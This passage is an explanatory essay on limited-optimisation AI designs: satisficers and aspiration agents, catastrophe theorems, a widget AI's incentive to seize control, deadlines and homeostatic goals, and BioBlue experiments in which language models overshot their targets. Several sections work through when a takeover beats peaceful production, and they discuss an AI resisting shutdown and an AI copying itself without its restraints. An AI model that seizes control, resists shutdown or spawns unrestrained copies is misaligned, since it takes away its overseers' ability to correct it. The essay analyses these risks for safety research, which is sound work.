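The SatisfIA project, which designs agents that do not maximise, changes the goal as well as the search. Its agents have aspirations, which are goals stated as constraints, such as making the expected value of *v* equal 15. At each step the agent finds one action that puts the expected total at or below its target and another that puts it at or above. It then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the target. If a cautious plan yields 10 widgets and an ambitious one yields 30, the agent picks the ambitious one with probability ¼, because ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 30 = 15. After acting, it calculates a new target for the next step. The team proved that the agent meets its aspiration as long as the target is achievable and the agent's model has the correct probabilities.

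Requiring only E(*v*) = 15 removes Armstrong's variance term. The agent fully meets its goal once the average is right, so it gains nothing from spare machines, cameras or a conquered government. But the goal allows a factory that tosses a coin every morning and makes either 0 or 30 widgets, a variance of 225 that few owners would want. It also allows a takeover, since an AI that seized the world and made exactly 15 widgets would satisfy it. As with the satisficer, the result depends on how the agent chooses among the options that qualify.

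The SatisfIA team regards the freedom to choose among policies as the main advantage of the approach. Usually only one policy, or very few, will maximise a given quantity, but a great many will give it a particular average, so designers can select among them for safety. The team advised against strictly selecting the policy with the least variability, for two reasons. Few actions may keep variability low, which would leave little room for safety criteria. Many of its members also thought that randomness tends to make an agent safer, an intuition they share with supporters of quantilizers. The team preferred to make low-variability actions more likely without making them compulsory.

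In one example, an agent must come home with fourteen apples within a week and can pick or eat at most six a day. Early in the week it can do almost anything and make up the difference later. But if it has only two apples with two days left, it must pick six each day.

The team used the same example to test two simple rules for keeping the agent's behaviour moderate. One rule made it pick six apples on the first day, six on the second and two on the third, then lie in the grass. The other made it do nothing for four days, then pick two, six and six. Both rules led to the extreme action they were supposed to prevent, because they looked only one step ahead. The team planned to study measures that look further ahead, but warned that any combined measure of safety might leave something out and so become another badly specified objective. It therefore recommended keeping some randomness even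 when choosing by safety.

These reasons differ from Armstrong's, since the apple example involves no takeover, but they lead to the same advice about variance. An agent told to minimise variance subject to E(*v*) = 15 would have the incentive he described. A ceiling on variance would avoid this. If the goal required an average of 15 and a variance of at most 4, the coin-tossing factory would fail, ordinary production would pass, and the agent would gain nothing by reducing the variance below 4. Ordinary production would have to be able to meet the ceiling, for the same reason that a strict margin is dangerous for a quantilizer. The team suggested similar leeway for the average, because hitting an exact value might require unusually precise and therefore risky policies. An agent could instead aim for an average between, say, 14 and 16.

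### Limited optimisation in 2026

A more general theorem has since strengthened the case for limiting optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that maximise a fixed score, which depends only on outcomes and stands in for what the designer really wants. The paper defines performance as catastrophic when it falls below a threshold that the designer could have reached with an agent that knew nothing about the world, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there.

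Marklund and colleagues' main result is a lower limit on how much information about the designer's wishes the score must contain for the agent to avoid catastrophe. The limit is the product of two factors. One grows as safe outcomes become rarer, because identifying one then takes more information. The other is 1/*p*, where *p* is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any one specific outcome. This factor is needed because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the score has to identify many alternatives. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggested that the limit might be millions or billions of terabytes.

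The size of the limit depends heavily on the inputs. On the paper's scale, where the best outcome is worth 1, suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, optimising an unrelated score is worth 0.01, and *p* is one in a billion. The formula then gives about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. If *p* is one in 10²⁰, with the other inputs unchanged, it gives about 29 million terabytes. The limit also rises as safe outcomes become rarer, though much more slowly.

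The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises its score exactly and that the values of different outcomes are independent. The second assumption is unrealistic, since a world with 15 widgets and a world with 14 are about equally good. Marklund and colleagues relaxed it by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, but they still treated the groups as independent. Where the theorem's conditions do hold, it predicts a bad result for a fixed target even without a variance term, because "Make 15 widgets" contains very little information about what people want.

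A second theorem, which they named Goldilocks' law, concerns agents that optimise less. However little information the score contains, some score and some level of optimisation will do better than an agent that knows nothing, provided that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good. The agent in this theorem gains points for its score and loses points for moving away from a baseline distribution of policies, much as a quantilizer stays near its base. A number λ sets how much the score counts. The resulting agent picks each plan with probability proportional to

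*D*(*a*) × exp(λ × expected utility of *a*).

In the widget example, near-total control scores about 0.25 more than buffer stocks, so at λ = 1 this rule multiplies the base-distribution odds of control over buffer stocks by only 1.28. At λ = 100 it multiplies them by about 70 billion, and the agent almost always seizes control. A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. This agent has no such fixed cap, so its safety depends on how small the gain from control is and how high the designers set λ. The theorem proves that a good λ exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

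Developers already use similar methods when they train large language models by reinforcement learning. They often penalise a model for moving too far from the one they started with, or stop the training early. Marklund and colleagues noted that such limits also reduce how much value an AI can produce. They suggested that an agent might need fewer limits if it kept learning what people want while it worked, but left the question of when that would prevent a catastrophe to future research.

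## Objections: risky takeovers, deadlines and competing goals

Supporters of quantilizers and similar designs hope to prevent a takeover by limiting the agent's search for the best plan. Other critics doubt that even an ordinary maximiser with a fixed target would attempt a takeover, because it might fail or a better-written goal would make it pointless.

### Seizing control is a gamble

Each policy in Armstrong's list, including taking over the world, has one certain result. A real takeover attempt could fail, and an AI that dislikes variance would have to count that possibility against the plan. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow warned against assuming that an agent will pursue something just because it would be useful to have. He wrote that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt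 would take time he would rather spend on other things and might not succeed.

The widget numbers show how much the risk matters. Suppose that a failed takeover leaves the factory with no widgets, which scores −225, and that a successful one brings near-total control, which scored −0.0001 in the earlier illustration. If the attempt fails with probability *p*, its expected utility is

−225*p* − 0.0001(1 − *p*).

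Ordinary production scored −4, so the takeover beats it only if *p*, the takeover's risk of failure, is below about 1.8%. Buffer stocks scored −0.25, so the takeover beats them only if *p* is below about 0.11%, or 1 in 900. At a 1% risk of failure, the takeover has about nine times the variance of buffer stocks, which makes it the worse plan for an AI that wants a steady count.

A more capable AI would be less likely to fail at a takeover, but it would also be better at running a factory. If it could use buffer stocks to cut the standard deviation from 0.5 widgets to 0.1, it would accept a takeover only if the risk of failure was below about 1 in 23,000. Capability therefore makes a takeover more attractive only if it reduces the risk of failure faster than it improves the peaceful alternatives. That seems most likely for an AI far stronger than anyone who might oppose it. *Will artificial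 agents pursue power by default?* similarly concludes that the general tendency to seek power is a better guide to behaviour when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

The calculation also changes if the AI expects to run production for many days and adds up its daily scores. The table shows the highest risk of failure at which a takeover on the first day still beats keeping buffer stocks.

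| Days of production ahead | If failure ends production for good | If failure costs one day's production |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 100 | 0.11% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.11% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 0.11% | 92% |

If failure is permanent, a longer future increases the possible gain and the possible loss equally, so the threshold doesn't change. If failure costs only a day, the AI risks a fixed loss for a gain that grows with every day it stays in control. The right-hand column assumes that people who had just defeated a takeover would put the AI back in charge the next morning, which is hard to believe. An AI whose failed attempt went unnoticed would come closer to losing only a day.

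The AI's utility also depends on how many widgets there are, not on who makes them. If people shut the AI down after a failed takeover and a human manager restored ordinary production the next day, failure would reduce its utility much less. With 1,000 days ahead, the AI would accept a risk of failure of up to about 6%.

These figures all assume that nobody will interfere with an AI that keeps to its buffer stocks. Suppose instead that each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody permanently closes the factory. Over 1,000 days, the factory would then be closed for about 37% of the time on average. Because the AI expects to lose that much production anyway, it would accept up to about a 37% risk that a takeover fails, even if failure also meant permanent closure. The risk of failure is therefore a strong objection only if the AI expects people to leave its factory running.

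### What we can predict about an agent with random desires

Gallow's main question was what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, which he called Sia, if we knew nothing about what she wanted. Sia's desires give a number to every "world", or way that things might turn out, and Gallow treated these numbers as random draws. He assumed that the expected number is the same for every world, that each number is as likely to be above its expected value as below it by the same amount, and that learning one world's number doesn't help us predict the others.

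Under these assumptions, Gallow proved that Sia is as likely to prefer any option *A* to another option *B* as the reverse. With three or more options, however, some can be likelier than others to come out on top. For this result he also assumed that the random numbers follow the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the description of each world includes what Sia chose, so that two options never lead to the same world. Write *P*(*W*) for the probability that an option leads to world *W*. The spread in our estimate of the option's expected utility is then proportional to

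√(Σ *P*(*W*)²).

This number is 1 for an option certain to lead to one world, and √(4 × 1/16) = ½ for an option that could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. The uncertain option's value is an average of four random values, and averages tend to fall near the middle, whereas the certain option's value is a single random value that may be very high or very low. If Sia chooses between one certain option and two of these uncertain ones, she will pick the certain one about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30% of the time. She is also more likely to rank the certain option last.

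This bias towards options that leave less to chance may seem to support Armstrong. A reader of Gallow's draft asked whether it implied a bias towards eliminating other agents, since eliminating them would make the world more predictable. Gallow replied that by "bias" he meant only that Sia was more likely to choose an option than if she picked at random. He thought that even if the reader was right, we should consider it very unlikely that Sia would try to eliminate other agents.

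He also doubted the inference. The world might be more predictable once humans were gone, but the outcome of a plan to eliminate them would depend on how they responded, and people under attack may be harder to predict than people left in peace. The plan as a whole could therefore have a less predictable outcome than the alternatives.

Gallow found a second bias, towards choices that allow more choices later. He noted that this need not favour seizing power, because other agents tend to force decisions on us, so a future without humans could contain fewer choices. Nor does it amount to a bias towards survival. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and each time she survives she gets the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so if her desires are random, she will probably play. In another reply,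 Gallow said that the two biases conflict for power-seeking plans, which are more numerous but leave more to chance, and that he had no idea which would be stronger.

We know the goal of Armstrong's AI, but not Sia's. The uncertainty that Sia avoids is also about the whole course of history, while Armstrong's AI minimises only the variance in the number of widgets. It could conquer the world to protect its widget count and disrupt everything else without lowering its utility. Gallow's theorem therefore doesn't confirm Armstrong's argument, nor does his conclusion that the case for catastrophe is weak refute it. But Gallow's reply about humans does apply to the widget AI, because the AI's expected utility includes the risks of attempting a takeover as well as the calm that might follow.

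The assumption of random desires is also open to doubt. Gallow granted it for the sake of argument, but noted that an agent trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. If so, a known goal like Armstrong's is more useful to study.

### Deadlines and yearly quotas

Gallow gave another example in which seeking power would be irrational. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources or inventing technology would delay the milk. One critic replied that this example covers only the time before the milk arrives. Afterwards, Sia might turn the Earth into computers to confirm that she had delivered it, as Bostrom's AI might to check its paperclips. The critic called this the over-verification problem and proposed solving it with a time limit. If Sia is told to deliver the milk within ten minutes, then after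 ten minutes she has either succeeded or failed.

An agent told to act "as soon as possible" can still go back to the shop if it discovers a mistake, so it always has some reason to check. Once a deadline has passed, an agent can no longer correct its mistakes, so checking is useless. Suppose the widget AI's utility depends only on the number of widgets in the warehouse at midnight on Friday. From Saturday onwards, nothing it does can change its score, so it gains nothing by recounting. It has no reason to stop working either, since every action is now equally good, and its designers would still need to add a rule, such as one telling it to switch itself off.

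A deadline does not remove the incentive Armstrong described, because his AI can act before the deadline. Machines break down and suppliers fail during the week, and the AI gains from preventing this before the widgets are counted. The deadline protects people only if it leaves too little time for a takeover. An AI has few opportunities to seize anything in ten minutes, but many of the jobs people would want to give a powerful AI take much longer. An AI that must have 15 widgets ready in ten years has plenty of time.

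The same critic argued that a repeated quota, such as exactly 10 million paperclips a year, would also be fairly safe. Turning the planet into checking equipment might provoke human resistance or cause an unforeseen geological disaster, either of which could disrupt the next year's production. Even if these risks were small, they would be greater than the chance that the AI had still miscounted after thousands of recounts.

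This is a good argument against endless recounting, because the possible gain soon becomes tiny. It is less effective against Armstrong, because a factory's output keeps varying and the AI gains from steadying it every year. A yearly quota also gives the AI a reason to resist shutdown, which could make it miss the quota every year afterwards. A single short deadline is safer for Armstrong's problem because the AI doesn't care whether it is shut down once the deadline has passed. Under a quota, the critic's defence works only if a failed takeover would leave the AI much worse off and the AI expects people to let production continue if it behaves well.

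### Several targets at once

People rarely keep checking anything forever, partly because they have other things to do. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, has argued that AI systems should also have other things to do. His model is homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, food and water within healthy limits. A homeostatic goal has a fixed target that the agent must keep meeting over time. Pihlakas proposed giving an AI many of these goals together and penalising the square of each miss, so that one large miss counts for more than several small ones adding up to the same amount.

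Squaring the error gives the AI less reason to improve a goal the closer that goal is to its target. With buffer stocks in place, perfect control could add only 0.25 points to the widget score. An AI with other targets would usually do better to work on whichever goal was furthest off. Pihlakas expected an agent whose targets were all roughly met to settle down and rest, and to be easier to interrupt than a maximiser with one unlimited goal.

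A second target can also give the AI a reason not to take over. Suppose the factory must keep its electricity use at 100 units a day and near-total control would require 101. The AI would lose 1 point for the extra unit, more than the 0.25 it would gain from steadier widget production. But this deters the AI only if a takeover disturbs one of the targeted quantities, and a list of targets can leave things out just as a single target can.

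Armstrong's formula reveals another difficulty. If the AI has several quantities *v*ᵢ with targets *t*ᵢ and means *m*ᵢ, its expected utility is

−Σ var(*v*ᵢ) − Σ (*m*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ)².

Every target adds a variance that the AI can gain by reducing. With ten targets, each with a variance of 0.25, perfect control over all of them would gain it 2.5 points, compared with 0.25 for a single target. Goals restrain one another when progress on one harms the others, but a powerful enough AI might steady them all at once. Pihlakas recognised a version of this danger in safety rules. He wrote that an AI with too strong a safety constraint might use up the universe's resources to verify that it was completely safe, so that constraint also needs diminishing returns.

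A commenter raised a different problem, involving an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but is lazy, meaning it mildly dislikes every thought and action. It wouldn't build a fortress around the bin to slightly improve its chances. But it could rent a server, copy its own program without the part that makes it lazy, and let the copy work on protecting the paperclips. The commenter compared this to a person in debt who takes a stimulant to hold down a desk job. Having other goals would not prevent this, because the original AI could pursue them while the copy built the fortress.

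Pihlakas agreed that this could happen and described homeostasis as one of several properties a safe AI would need. But he disputed that the AI could use a helper without any penalty. The AI would be responsible for whatever its helper did, and a helper that used too many resources on walls could interfere with the AI's other targets. He also questioned the task, because somebody who orders 100 paperclips probably intends to take them away, so the AI has no need to keep 100 in the bin forever.

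His point about the other targets is the strongest part of this reply, because it gives the AI a reason to restrain the helper. If the fortress uses up electricity that the AI is supposed to conserve, the AI loses points no matter who builds it. Legal responsibility is a weaker restraint, because it affects the AI's choice only if the AI cares about the penalty. If the helper's work harmed people without disturbing any target, the commenter's objection would still hold.

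### Language models that lose their targets

In *BioBlue* (2025, revised 2026), Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models could keep to goals of this kind. They gave four tasks to Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. Each model attempted each task ten times, for 100 steps each time, and received a written report of its rewards after every step. In one task, the model had to keep a quantity near a target despite random changes. In another, it had to do this with two quantities. In the third, it collected two goods, each of which brought less reward the more of it the model already had. In the fourth, it had to harvest potatoes without preventing them from growing back.

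Both models mostly succeeded with one target. With two, they often did well for a while and then began to increase one quantity without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini started adding 15 units, then 20, then 25, and was adding 325 by the 99th step. That quantity finished 10,978 above its target of 100, while the other finished only 3 above its target.

Something similar happened with the two goods, where the best strategy was to collect both. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even mixture but was soon spending its whole allowance on the first good, and it ended with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. A hint that balance was beneficial improved the results but did not prevent every failure. In the potato task, GPT-4o mini tended to harvest too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much.

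Pihlakas and Kuriakose reported no failure rates because they wanted to illustrate the kinds of failure, not rank the models. They released the raw data for anyone who wanted to calculate totals. In the forum post *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explained that averages would hide the pattern, because the failures started at different steps and affected different goals, and that a model that started to run away usually did not recover. That makes the individual runs informative, but without rates we can't tell how common the problem was, and two small models from 2024 are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

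The cause is also uncertain. *BioBlue* hypothesises in its latest abstract that a model increasingly continues the pattern of its own recent answers instead of following its original instructions. This would explain a sequence like 15, 20, 25, but the abstract does not explain why the runaway behaviour appeared only when the model had more than one goal.

Armstrong feared an AI that keeps its target and goes to excessive lengths to secure it, whereas the models in *BioBlue* dropped a target and produced far too much. Under a squared penalty like Armstrong's, finishing 10,978 units too high would score about −120 million, so an agent maximising that utility would have stopped adding units much earlier. The runs are evidence that a model given a fixed target may not pursue it reliably, which is a separate reason to doubt that fixed targets are safe.

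The models' success with one target also doesn't count against Armstrong, because they had no way to make that target excessively secure. They could choose how much to add at each step, but they could not reduce the random changes. A direct test of his argument would let an agent spend resources to reduce those changes, for example by buying spare machines or locking other people out of the factory. The experimenters could then see whether it kept doing so after the count was steady enough for any practical purpose, and whether it preferred locking people out to buying machines. Rhinehart and colleagues' experiments with particle-stopping agents come close to such a test, but those agents had no target amount to protect.
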